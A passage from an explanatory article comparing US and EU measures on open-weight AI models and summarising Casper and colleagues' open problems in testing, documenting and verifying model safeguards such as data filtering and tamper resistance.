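The recommendations are not law, and two related proposals that Zhou describes had not become law as of mid-October. One bill would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", and a section of the Senate's defence bill would exclude a list of Chinese models from defence work. The Senate section also covers models derived from the listed ones by fine-tuning or merging, so a contractor apparently couldn't use a DeepSeek model for defence work even after adding strong safeguards to it.

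| Measure | Credit for built-in safeguards | Evidence about the released model |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Possible, as one part of a developer's safety case | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| White House framework, as reported | None reported; US open models are exempt | None from exempt models at release |
| House committees' recommendations | None among those Smalley lists | Systematic evaluation of Chinese models |
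| Senate defence bill, as proposed | None described; origin decides | None described |

None of these measures sets a specific standard for showing that a safeguard works at the size of the released model. The EU code comes closest because it calls for tests of the model itself, but it leaves the developer to argue that its safeguards are strong enough.

### What researchers say is missing

Casper and colleagues identify 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several would have to be solved before a regulator could write such a standard. Testers have no common procedure for tampering with models, and they measure attacks in different units, such as steps, tokens or compute. Casper and colleagues warn that without an agreed procedure, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on whatever test they choose.

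Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned curating data for safety, though some of these passages concerned later training rather than pretraining. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tampering tests. None mentioned staged deployment, methods for tracing copies or training for tamper resistance. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned no safeguards in any of these five categories. Companies may do more than they document, and Thinking Machines has since reported a fine-tuning study. But a regulator could not have judged the safeguards of most of these models from their documentation.

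No known study had compared a large model that knows a dangerous subject with a large filtered model that doesn't, on complex, realistic tasks where both can search the web. Human experts search better than novices, so a filtered model might make poor use of what it finds. In that case, filtering would be more effective than the tests with a single abstract in the prompt suggest.

The other gap is verifying that a developer has removed a subject from its training data. Cryptographic proofs of training could in principle confirm this without exposing the data, but producing one for a model with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of data points, currently takes far too much computing.

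Casper and colleagues also write that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Some models might enable serious misuse if published, even with safeguards, while others might hold back science or concentrate power if kept closed. They want more research on both possibilities, but note that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. The US framework, as reported, does not provide one, since an American company that spent millions of dollars on a filtered model would get the same exemption as a competitor that published its weights with no safeguards.
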